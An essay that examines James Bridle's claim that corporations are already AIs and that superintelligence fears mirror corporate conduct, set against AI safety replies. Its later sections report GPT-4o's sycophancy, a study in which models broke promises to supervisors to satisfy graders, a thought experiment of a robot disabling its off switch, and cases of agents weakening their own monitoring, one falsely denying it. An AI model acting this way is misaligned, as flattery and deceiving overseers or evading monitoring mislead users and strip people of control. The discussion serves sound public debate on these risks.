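# James Bridle's Critique of Corporate AI and of Superintelligence Fears

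## Why does James Bridle say that corporations are already artificial intelligences?

James Bridle (born 1980) is a British writer, artist and technologist who lives in Greece and uses they/them pronouns. Bridle studied computer science and cognitive science to master's level at University College London, finishing in 2004 with a dissertation on creative uses of artificial intelligence. By graduation they "hate[d] computers", according to Prospect's *James Bridle* (2022), and they went into traditional book publishing, but the arrival of e-books soon meant dealing with computers again. Bridle then turned to art, much of it about how digital networks affect physical life. Their subjects included military drones and the deportation of asylum seekers, and for one project they built a self-driving car at home.

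Bridle then wrote *New Dark Age* (2018), which is about living inside technical systems too large for any one person to understand. Bridle calls this condition "unknowing". In *An Ecological Technology*, a conversation with Vaughan-Lee, they describe it as frightening but useful, because it forces people to admit that they cannot control everything. While working on their next book, *Ways of Being* (2022), Bridle came to see the same gap in human understanding in the natural world, and found it more interesting there. They wrote the book on the Greek island of Aegina, where they had moved in early 2020, according to Grow by Ginkgo (2023). In it, they discuss apes, octopuses, slime moulds and forests, and ask what intelligence would mean if humans were no longer the measure of it. Bridle makes the claim about corporations in the introduction.

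Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a page, planning a route or writing software. Superintelligence means machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

### The argument in *Ways of Being*

In *Rethinking intelligence*, an excerpt from the introduction, Bridle says conference audiences like to ask when "real" AI will arrive, meaning the superintelligent kind that surpasses people and takes their place. Bridle answers that "it's already here. It's corporations." Bridle argues that an AI need not be a robot or a computer, though people picture it that way. On Bridle's account, an AI has clear goals, sensors for reading the world, and effectors for acting on it. Some things attract it and others repel it, which Bridle calls pleasure and pain. It also has the resources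 to carry out its will, and enough legal and social standing that others attend to its needs. Bridle says a modern corporation has all of these traits, with growth and profit as its pleasure and lawsuits and a falling share price as its pain.

The literary critic Alan Jacobs quotes more of the passage on the blog ayjay. In it, Bridle writes that corporations mostly use humans as their sensors and effectors, along with logistics networks and financial markets. Bridle adds that corporations lack empathy and loyalty, and that they are hard, "although not impossible", to kill.

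Bridle's book opens with an oil company, the Spanish firm Repsol, which used AI to look for oil in Greece. Suppose that shares in a company like this fall by a tenth. Finance staff see the fall on their screens, next to the drop in the crude price that caused it. Even if the company feels nothing, the fall counts as pain because of its effects. Borrowing becomes more expensive, a takeover becomes easier, and shareholders begin to ask about a new chief executive. So managers cut the exploration budget, sell a refinery and lay off drillers, and perhaps they send lobbyists to ask a ministry for cheaper licences. When the share price recovers, the cuts stop. The company pays for all this with its own cash and credit, and it is the company, not anyone in it, that owns the refinery, signs the contracts and can sue the ministry. An engineer who thinks the drilling is wrong can argue or resign, but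 someone else will take the job.

That loop from signal to response does exist, and it doesn't depend on any particular person. "Sensors" and "effectors" are also standard textbook terms for parts of a robot or software agent, so Bridle's use of them is reasonable. But legal standing isn't part of any usual definition of AI, and a chess program works without it. By adding a trait that corporations have and machines generally lack, Bridle makes corporations seem more like AI than they are.

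A larger gap is that the audience asked about superintelligence, but the list doesn't specify how capable a system has to be. Even a device as simple as a thermostat would come close to qualifying if it had money and legal representation. Bridle describes an agent, something that pursues goals by sensing and acting, and a corporation can be an agent without being any smarter than the people who run it.

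### Hive organisms and slow AIs

Bridle credits much of this picture to Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer. In a December 2010 blog post, Stross tried to explain why voters feel powerless and compared the age of corporate control to the aftermath of an alien invasion. He described corporations as "hive organisms" whose workers come and go and put the collective's goals of growth, profitability and pain avoidance ahead of their own. Bridle quotes this description but owes Stross slightly more than the quotation shows. In the fuller text of the post on ayjay, Stross had already named lawsuits and a drop in shareholder value as the sources of corporate pain.

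Stross's post drew two objections within days, and both are relevant to Bridle. Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, argued that Stross should have blamed capital rather than corporations. Marx had described capital, money invested only to make more money, as the alien power that governs workers and owners alike, and a single firm is just one of the places where this happens. Frase added that since people made these "aliens" themselves, a robot takeover would be the better story. The economist Paul Krugman, whose column Futurismic quoted, instead blamed individuals. He saw Lehman Brothers, AIG and Anglo Irish Bank, companies at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, as cases of greedy people using the corporate form to enrich themselves and often wrecking the company in the process.

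The remedy depends on who is right. If the agent is capital, breaking up a bad company changes little, because its rivals are seeking the same returns. If Krugman is right, prosecutors should pursue individuals. The introduction to *Ways of Being* treats the firm as the agent, but Bridle has since leaned towards Frase's view. In *James Bridle on Modes of Intelligence*, Bridle told Young that oil companies without AI would send people out with chisels, and that the computers serve something much more powerful, the profit motive.

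The technology writer Tim Maly had moved the idea from aliens to AI by 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. Maly began with a standard worry about AI, that designers will give a machine a goal close to human good but not identical to it, and that the machine will behave well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Maly suggested that the pursuit of profit might have followed this pattern, bringing new products and better living for a long time until firms found that they could reshape the world to suit themselves. Maly called these thoughts hasty and warned that the history of racism and colonialism makes any claim about the benefits of profit-seeking hard to defend.

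Stross took up the AI version in a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year British law let anyone register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. Stross also explains why companies in different trades behave alike, which Bridle's list does not. AI theorists use the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Stross applies this thesis to firms, which must all bring in revenue or go under, whether they make cars, brew beer or sell insurance.

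### What the comparison is for

Others had been describing corporations as artificial intelligences for a decade, and Bridle used the idea for several purposes. One was to deflate the notion of AI. In Green Dreamer's *James Bridle*, a podcast interview from the start of 2023, they give this as a reason for pointing to corporations, and say that existing AI is "just not that interesting" because it is only a lot of very powerful computers. They still held this view in 2025, when they told Vermeulen, in *Interview with James Bridle*, that today's AI is "just quite complicated software".

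Dismissing software as mere statistics fits awkwardly with the claim that corporations are artificial intelligences. It describes only what software is made of, and a corporation's people, contracts and filing systems sound no more impressive. If a corporation can be intelligent despite being made of such things, being made of statistics cannot rule out intelligence in software. Bridle's broader view partly answers this objection. They hold that intelligence arises in relationships rather than inside a self-contained object, so a company full of people might have it where a computer alone does not. But even on that view, calling the software complicated does not establish what it can do once people and companies are using it.

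The other use is political, and it follows from *New Dark Age*. Bridle (2024), in *AI is doing exactly what its creators want it to do*, explains that they talk about corporations as AI because people already live inside complex, opaque systems over which they have little control. Financial markets and governments are examples. People also have ways of dealing with such systems, from art to political activism. Seen like this, AI is one more powerful institution, with owners, and the public can argue about it as it argues about the others. (Bridle also uses "corporate AI" for the software that companies build in their own image. That is a separate claim, and it could be true even if corporations were not AIs at all.)

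### The reply from AI safety

Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have often heard this comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, responds to it in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that a company's advantage over its best employee depends on whether people can divide the task among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have hired the strongest player available, but it would then have played only about as well as that player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against players from the rest of the world who cooperated over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design,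 and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes the same case with numbers in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason about the world in general, as people do). Miles simulated a team in which everyone proposes an idea and the team keeps the best one. The quality of each idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. As Miles reads the results, a hundred people do about 25 per cent better than one person, and a thousand people get to around 135. An exact calculation gives higher figures, roughly 150 and 165, but the gains shrink just as clearly, since the first hundred people add about 50 points and the next nine hundred add about 15. Real teams do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and because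 somebody has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake, and Miles points out that a committee of experts would have rejected it.

A company's speed is also limited. It can do an enormous amount of work in a year, but it cannot react faster than the people who make its decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, numbers and quality of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations nearest to the kind based on numbers, but they do not meet his definition of that kind either, because he reserves the term for groups much more powerful than any that now exist.

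Yudkowsky's last point is that the people inside a company have interests of their own, which limit what the company will do. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but says their staff would still balk at a plan that killed everybody, themselves included. A superintelligent machine need not contain anyone who would object. Yudkowsky therefore objects when people call corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Bridle comes close to doing this in the Green Dreamer interview, where they call capitalism the single greatest threat to humanity. Bridle does treat superhuman computers as science fiction, but asserts this more than they argue for it.

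The reply seems right that corporations are not superintelligent, and that Bridle's answer to the conference audience is a good joke that does not address their question. But a fair amount of the comparison survives, because most of it never depended on superintelligence. Miles accepts that corporations are more or less agents, and generally intelligent ones. If so, an artificial entity with human-level intelligence or less can pursue a goal that few of its members care about, do a great deal of damage and be very hard to stop. That should trouble anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it outthinks everybody.

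Bridle's political point is weaker. Laws and campaigns work on corporations partly because, as the reply says, companies react slowly and their managers can go to jail. Even so, the record Stross sets out is mixed. Legislators did force carmakers to make cars much safer. But the European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people, and Uber had been running for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. If lawmakers fall this far behind firms that make decisions at human speed, the comparison offers little reassurance about anything faster. It works better for the AI that companies sell now, because a court can reach its owner.

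Miles also assumes, for simplicity, that corporations do not themselves use AI, because otherwise "the problem gets recursive". That assumption no longer fits large companies. Repsol has used machine learning across its refineries with Google's help, and Stross was already describing firms that automate their own processes at an increasing pace. The limits in Yudkowsky's reply come from human staff. Each decision that a company hands to software removes a person who needed time to think and might have said no. A firm that automated most of its decisions would escape much of the limit on its thinking and most of the risk of refusal, but it would keep its bank account, lawyers and legal personhood. Legal standing, which looked out of place on Bridle's list, would then matter a good deal.

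## Does AI take on the character of the companies that build it?

Bridle told Green Dreamer that an AI "raised" inside a large capitalist corporation will see the world as that corporation does. It will seek profit, care little about the consequences of its actions and overlook the lives and health of the people and other organisms around it. Bridle introduces this claim as a metaphor, "not necessarily reality", but a moment later says "that's simply what it's going to be".

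In *Ways of Being*, Bridle puts the same idea in terms of evolution, arguing that today's AI systems care too much about winning, control and dominance because they evolved in a narrow niche of company boardrooms and growing inequality. On this view, getting different systems requires changing the niche. Software does not literally evolve in boardrooms, so the claim needs a mechanism. A company chooses the jobs its AI does, the material that goes into it and the behaviour that training rewards. Training is the most likely of these to give a machine anything like a character of its own, but Bridle's best-known examples concern jobs and materials.

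### The search for oil in Epirus

Bridle describes the wooden stakes used for oil exploration in Epirus as the tooth and claw marks of artificial intelligence. Epirus is a mountainous region of northwestern Greece with bears, wolves and some of Europe's oldest forests. Bridle went there to visit friends who were campaigning against the exploration, and found stakes and strips of tape running through woods, vineyards and villages. Work crews had laid out a vast grid and were setting off explosions. Repsol held the exploration contract, and in 2014 it had announced work with IBM on software to help it choose new oilfields and get more out of existing ones.

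It is unclear how much AI had to do with the stakes in Epirus. In *Modos de existir*, the Spanish edition of the book, Bridle (2024) recalls asking Repsol how much of the work there was done by AI and getting no answer, and adds that this is not really the point. At least one reviewer missed the caveat. The Nation's *James Bridle’s Dream of a Cybernetic Forest* describes the stakes as coordinates that Repsol's AI had plotted.

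Repsol had also left before the book appeared. In March 2021 it announced that it would pull out of the Ioannina block in Epirus, which Energypress described as still at a pre-drilling stage. It passed its 60 per cent share to its Greek partner, Energean. Under its new business plan, Repsol would stay in only 14 of 34 markets and cut yearly spending on exploration and production from €2.4 billion in 2019 to €1.6 billion by 2025. According to Serbia Energy, the two partners gave up another block in the same part of Greece because the oil price had fallen sharply and they wanted to reduce their environmental footprint.

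Energean continued for a while, and in early 2023 the Region of Epirus (2023) invited public comment on the company's plan for a test well, "Epirus 1". But Energean withdrew too, according to Euro2day's *PASOK*, and by spring 2026 Euro2day's *Hydrocarbons* listed Ioannina among the areas companies had returned to the Greek state. Some of those companies had found no reserves worth developing, and others had run into bureaucracy and local opposition, so Bridle's friends may have contributed to the outcome. The state may offer the area again.

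Repsol cut back here when the oil price fell, much as Bridle says companies do, but the character of its software played no part. The buyer of a program that analyses seismic data decides whether to use it to find oil, hot water or somewhere to bury carbon dioxide. In 2020, after a report by Greenpeace, Google promised to stop building custom machine-learning tools for oil and gas extraction. The company had changed what it was willing to sell, not the character of its algorithms, and only in part, since Bridle points out that oil firms went on using its other services.

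Bridle largely accepts this. In the interview with Young, they said that oil companies without AI would send people out with chisels, and that it makes no difference whether the industry uses "a teaspoon or an AI". That may concede too much. In *Ways of Being*, Bridle observes that oil seeps out of the ground near the village of Dragopsa in Epirus, so nobody needs AI to find it, but companies need AI to exploit it. As the easy reserves run out, companies return to deposits that they had written off as too complex. If AI improves surveys enough to make such a deposit worth drilling, companies will extract oil that they would otherwise have left in the ground. Bridle does not estimate how much.

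### Five billion pictures

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Guardian published Bridle's essay *The stupidity of AI*. Much of it is about the material that companies feed to their models. Image generators learn from pictures with captions. LAION-5B, one of the largest collections, has more than five billion such pairs, which its makers gathered by running software over copies of web pages. The collection holds only the captions and the web addresses of the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on it downloads the pictures from those addresses.

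In 2022 a Californian artist who works under the name Lapine searched LAION's collection for her face. She found photographs that her doctor had taken in 2013 while treating her for a rare genetic condition. She had agreed to them only for her medical file. The doctor died in 2018, the pictures somehow reached the open web, and LAION's software picked them up.

Bridle calls this kind of AI "primitive accumulation", Karl Marx's term for the violent prehistory of capitalism. Marx argued that employers could hire masses of wage labourers only after people were separated from the land that fed them, which landlords in England did by fencing off the commons. In Bridle's version, the commons is culture, and technology companies take the work of generations of artists and writers without credit or payment, then sell back what their machines make of it.

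A painter whose pictures appear in LAION-5B still has the pictures, unlike a villager who lost the common and could no longer graze a cow there. The painter may later lose income, if a client who would have paid for an illustration generates one instead. That loss resembles the one Marx described, because his villagers also lost an independent living and had to take whatever work the new owners offered. Lapine's complaint, by contrast, concerns privacy, and it would be just as serious if nobody had made any money from her photographs.

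LAION, which assembled the collection, is a German non-profit association that gives its data away, although Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supported the work and trained its product on the data. The scraping therefore reflects badly on the companies that profit from it, but people with no profit motive were willing to do it too. Its effect on a model's character is harder to determine. A model that learns from the web picks up the web's prejudices, but these come from the millions of people who wrote it, and a university's model would pick them up from the same data.

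### What training rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, the company building it usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company decides what gets a high score, so if its character does shape its AI, this training is the most likely way it happens.

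On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of how this happened. The company combines many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, along with other changes that had each looked good alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

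OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was plain, and on Monday 28 April the company began to restore the old version.

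Bridle could fairly cite the launch decision as evidence. A company that depends on its users chose what those users liked over what its own experts sensed. But a profit motive isn't needed to explain the flattery itself, because training rewarded approval and the model produced what wins approval. A charity that trained a counselling chatbot on the same ratings would probably have ended up with a flattering one too.

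The episode doesn't show whether the model had learned a habit of agreeing with people or, more generally, to work out what the grader wants and supply it. A model that seeks the grader's approval in this way is hard to spot, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, devised a test to distinguish the two possibilities.

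Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If the copy that learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks uses them far more often than the other copy, the model is following the grader, since a model trying to please OpenAI's leaders would do the opposite. The difference between the two rates measures how strongly it follows the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most cases.

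They then applied it to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than the early one did, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictitious European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders, the results changed little during training.

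A further test examined honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping that promise and finishing its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finished tasks, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
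| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finished tasks | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without any invented documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition, perhaps because it had already learned to act as if finishing the task would be rewarded. The result is limited because the growth in grader-following was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and because OpenAI never released these snapshots as products.

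The most important result for the inheritance claim is that the late snapshot tended to go against what it had learned of the wishes of OpenAI's leaders. It did what it expected an automated marking system to reward. An AI that had absorbed its maker's interests would have done what those leaders wanted. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the model wanted OpenAI to make money.

Another of the team's results supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained two models to cheat on tests, and this made both more responsive to the grader's preferences. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. On a choice between two ways of building a list in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi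 K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training.

Bridle objects to corporations less for loving money than for pursuing a number and disregarding whoever is in the way, and could reply that a model that lies to finish its task does something similar. The resemblance is real, but it comes from training hard on a score, which calls for a different remedy. If the fault lies in the scoring rather than in corporate ownership, a cooperative that used the same grader would also produce a model that lies, and would need a better grader to produce a more honest one. Ownership still matters somewhat, because companies choose their graders under pressure to release products. Bridle's image of the niche fits this evidence better than their image of a child taking after its parents.

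### How stupid is it?

Bridle also makes several factual claims in *The stupidity of AI* that now look wrong. One is that academic AI research had produced no major breakthroughs for a couple of decades, and that the companies simply had more data and computing power. Neural networks are old, and scale explains a great deal, but the products Bridle was criticising also depended on two newer methods. The transformer (the T in ChatGPT) dates from 2017 and lets a model weigh each word against the others around it. Diffusion, which image generators use to turn random noise into a picture, dates from 2015.

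Bridle also claims that training a single AI model can emit the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, which estimated the emissions from Google's automated search through many possible designs for a language model. A company runs such a search once and then reuses the winning design, so the figure doesn't measure the training of a single model. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high and that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. They also estimated that training GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT model, emitted 552 tonnes, so Bridle's figure was too low for the kind of model the essay was about.

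In *Ways of Being* Bridle wrote that what an AI needs is oil. That is not quite right, because data centres run on electricity and power stations burn little oil, though many burn coal and gas. The larger worry about energy has grown. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

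The criticism in the essay's title has held up worst. Bridle called ChatGPT "inherently stupid" because it had read most of the internet but had no relation to reality, so it could only produce sentences that sounded about right. That was a reasonable description of many of its answers in early 2023, but not of what AI did in mathematics in 2026. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments. In this kind of work, a separate program checks every step and rejects a proof that only sounds right. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

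Bridle did tell Green Dreamer that computers are better than people at some problems, mostly mathematical ones. But Bridle's example was calculating the safe load for a bridge, and a new proof also takes ideas.

Elsewhere Bridle has given machines more credit. They told Vaughan-Lee that deep learning systems clearly do intelligent things in narrow domains, by processes unlike human thought. They told Young that machine intelligence is fascinating because it is so different from the human kind, and that people could collaborate with it. In 2024 Bridle was still calling AI one kind of intelligence among many, with a capitalist character that comes from its surroundings. This view has held up much better than the essay's, except that "narrow" no longer describes general-purpose models that write both software and proofs. It also strengthens the claim that AI inherits its makers' character. What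 training rewards matters more in a capable system than in a stupid one, because a capable system that has learned to satisfy its grader may find ways to do so that the grader's builders never considered.

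## Are fears of superintelligence really about corporate behaviour?

Some people who run AI companies say a superintelligent machine could end human life. Bridle thinks this fear reveals more about them than about machines. Bridle has explained the fear as payback, projection and diversion, often without distinguishing between the three.

Bridle told Green Dreamer that billionaires fear AI because they expect it to do to them "what they've been doing to everyone else". The introduction to *Ways of Being* similarly says that the heads of big corporations fear becoming obsolete because they would then be as vulnerable as everybody else to powerful entities that do not share their interests.

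Bridle argues that executives project their own behaviour onto superintelligence, and told Vaughan-Lee that the people who make AI "can only imagine other intelligences as being as dominating as they are". But animals, and people who aren't rich, show that there are other ways to be intelligent.

Bridle argues that warnings about superintelligence divert attention from corporate behaviour. Bridle told Young that the builders of AI go around the world warning of robot overlords so that nobody will worry about their "incredibly predatory forms of profit extraction". In 2024 Bridle wrote that powerful people will do anything to stay dominant, "including inventing fantasies of Skynet", the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

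These explanations are hard to reconcile. Payback and projection require executives to be afraid, but a person who invents a fantasy to distract the public is not afraid of it. Bridle could answer that some executives are frightened and others cynical, or that a sincere fear can still be convenient. Even so, evidence that executives mean what they say supports payback and projection and weakens the claim that they invented the fear as a distraction.

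The idea of payback also implies, awkwardly, that AI's makers would be right to worry, and so would everyone else. If AI takes on the character of the company that builds it, as Bridle argues, then a very powerful AI would treat its makers as companies treat people who are in the way. Bridle half concedes this in the Green Dreamer interview, where they say that the prospect is scary "if only large corporations and a couple of governments" build such systems, and large corporations do build the most capable ones.

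### Ted Chiang and the strawberry fields

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued in a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, that technologists who fear superintelligence are projecting their own behaviour onto it. He starts from an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI given the job of picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the whole planet into strawberry fields. Chiang says that every technology start-up would like to pursue its goals with the same single-mindedness. He argues that billionaires have unconsciously made "a devil in their own image", assuming that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves.

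Chiang considers whether the warnings were a ploy to distract people from Facebook's use of their data, and rejects the idea. If they were, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang concludes that the fears are "probably genuine".

Chiang also makes an argument that Bridle does not use. The strawberry AI can outwit all of humanity, yet it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, as nearly every adult can. Chiang calls this ability insight and says that corporations lack it too, because markets reward managers for ignoring their own judgement. But his corporate example weakens his argument, because the managers do have insight and the company carries on regardless. A machine might likewise understand that people don't want a planet of strawberries, but have no goal that makes this matter.

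The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made that point in his January 2018 Slate Star Codex reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He wrote that the people at Facebook know offline friendship is valuable, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He agreed with Chiang that corporations and superintelligent machines would resemble each other, but objected to using the resemblance as evidence that the machines will never exist. He argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

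Alexander is harsher about the psychology. He says he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows them well. In his example, a woman says that her husband hates their children, an amateur may suggest that she secretly hates them herself, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also says anyone can find resemblances of this kind, and he illustrates this with a mock theory that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities. He says Chiang has the history wrong too, because the worry began with Bostrom at Oxford and with Yudkowsky, and philosophers and scientists took it up before the tycoons did.

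Alexander's reply shows that the charge of projection doesn't prove the danger unreal, since a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. But the origin still matters. If executives expected AI to dominate only because they dominate others, learning this would leave their belief without support. Alexander's post offers no other support for it. When a reader complained about this in the comments, Alexander answered that he would respond to an argument about the danger itself when Chiang made one.

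### The robot that fetches coffee

An argument that does not depend on anyone's desire to dominate already existed in the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Stross applied to companies. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The best-known illustration comes from another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, who points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

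Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring its owner a coffee from the café, and it chooses the plan most likely to succeed. If nobody switches it off, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. If it disables the switch before setting out, there is a 1 per cent risk that it damages itself and fails, so its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. It therefore disables the switch.

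The robot would disable its off switch to make sure the coffee arrives, not because it fears death or wants power over its owner. Once the coffee has arrived, it has no reason to stay on. Whether the errand is fetching coffee or posting a letter, disabling the switch helps whenever a shutdown is more likely than the tampering is to spoil the errand. Similar reasoning would lead the robot to take a spare battery or somebody else's bicycle. The problem is that its goal gives no weight to the owner's wish to stop it.

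This argument directly answers the claim of projection, but only if the robot understands what the switch does, can reach it, and judges its plans only by whether they get the coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues changed the last condition in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by making the robot unsure what its owner wants.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the coffee is worth 1 to the owner, and a 10 per cent chance that it would do harm worth −3, perhaps because of a heart condition. Suppose also that there are no other risks, and that the owner presses the off switch only in the harmful case. The robot can expect a value of 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone, but only 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3) if it disables the switch, because it would then sometimes deliver a harmful coffee. So it leaves the switch alone. This works only while the robot remains unsure and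 the owner presses the switch for good reasons. Still, it shows that the danger depends on how engineers specify the goal, and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

### Is maximising a corporate idea?

Bridle has a good reply. The first coffee robot looks a lot like a company, because it pursues one number and ignores whatever that number leaves out. In *Ways of Being* Bridle argues that when venture-funded companies lead the development of AI, they build a "profit-seeking, extractive" definition of intelligence into machines, and that books and films repeat it until people cannot imagine any other. On this view, Omohundro and Bostrom are still projecting, because they start from the assumption that an intelligent being is one that maximises something.

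Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, develop a version of this argument that doesn't depend on the psychology of billionaires. They write that an oil well can extract oil, but must do so if it is also an investment. Like Frase, they trace the drive for profit to capital rather than to any one person or firm. They argue that people find it almost impossible to imagine a will that belongs to no one. When software starts to talk, people picture a mind behind the words and assume it has the only machine-like will they have lived under, the will to profit. Blix and Glimmer read the famous thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips this way, though they call their reading a suspicion. Alexander's complaint about amateur therapists doesn't apply to Blix and Glimmer, because they are describing an economy and not diagnosing anyone.

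James O'Sullivan lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, traces the idea of intelligence as pure calculation to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, a think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war. He contrasts it with the view, which he finds in Indigenous data projects and worker-run data trusts, that intelligence is bound to particular places and relationships. His history makes it harder to blame the idea of intelligence as calculation on Silicon Valley's billionaires, who came to it decades later. But strategists who planned for nuclear war were also used to thinking about domination.

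The rejoinder is right that maximising a score is only one model of intelligence, and a poor description of an octopus or of most people. But the argument for danger only has to hold for the machines that companies actually build, and companies train those machines by rewarding high scores. If corporate habits explain why engineers build maximisers, the danger has a corporate cause, but it is still there. Blix and Glimmer may then have explained both where the paper-clip story came from and how something like it could happen.

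Harm without any wish to dominate also occurs outside capitalism. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. So Bridle's rejoinder is a better argument for changing the remedy than for dismissing the danger. It directs attention to who builds these systems and what they reward, as Bridle intends.

### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 people could discuss real incidents instead of imaginary robots. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.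 It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

This counts against projection as an explanation of the whole fear. The models did harm by carrying out an assigned task, so people can fear such harm without imagining a machine that wants to rule. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models were told to attack systems and were mainly mistaken about which ones were real.

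A case closer to the coffee robot came in October, when ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had disabled their own monitoring. OpenAI said that on two occasions agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Bridle could cite all of this as evidence that AI from a capitalist company will be careless about consequences, but they could not then treat the fear of such systems as a fantasy. The incidents also weaken the diversion explanation's contrast between real harm now and imaginary harm later, because the models entered the systems of real organisations and the harm had already happened.

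### Who is afraid?

The payback explanation is about why billionaires are afraid, so it matters who else is afraid. The alarm of September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, he added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives choose sober words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account, but a researcher who has just resigned has less reason than an executive to promote the company.

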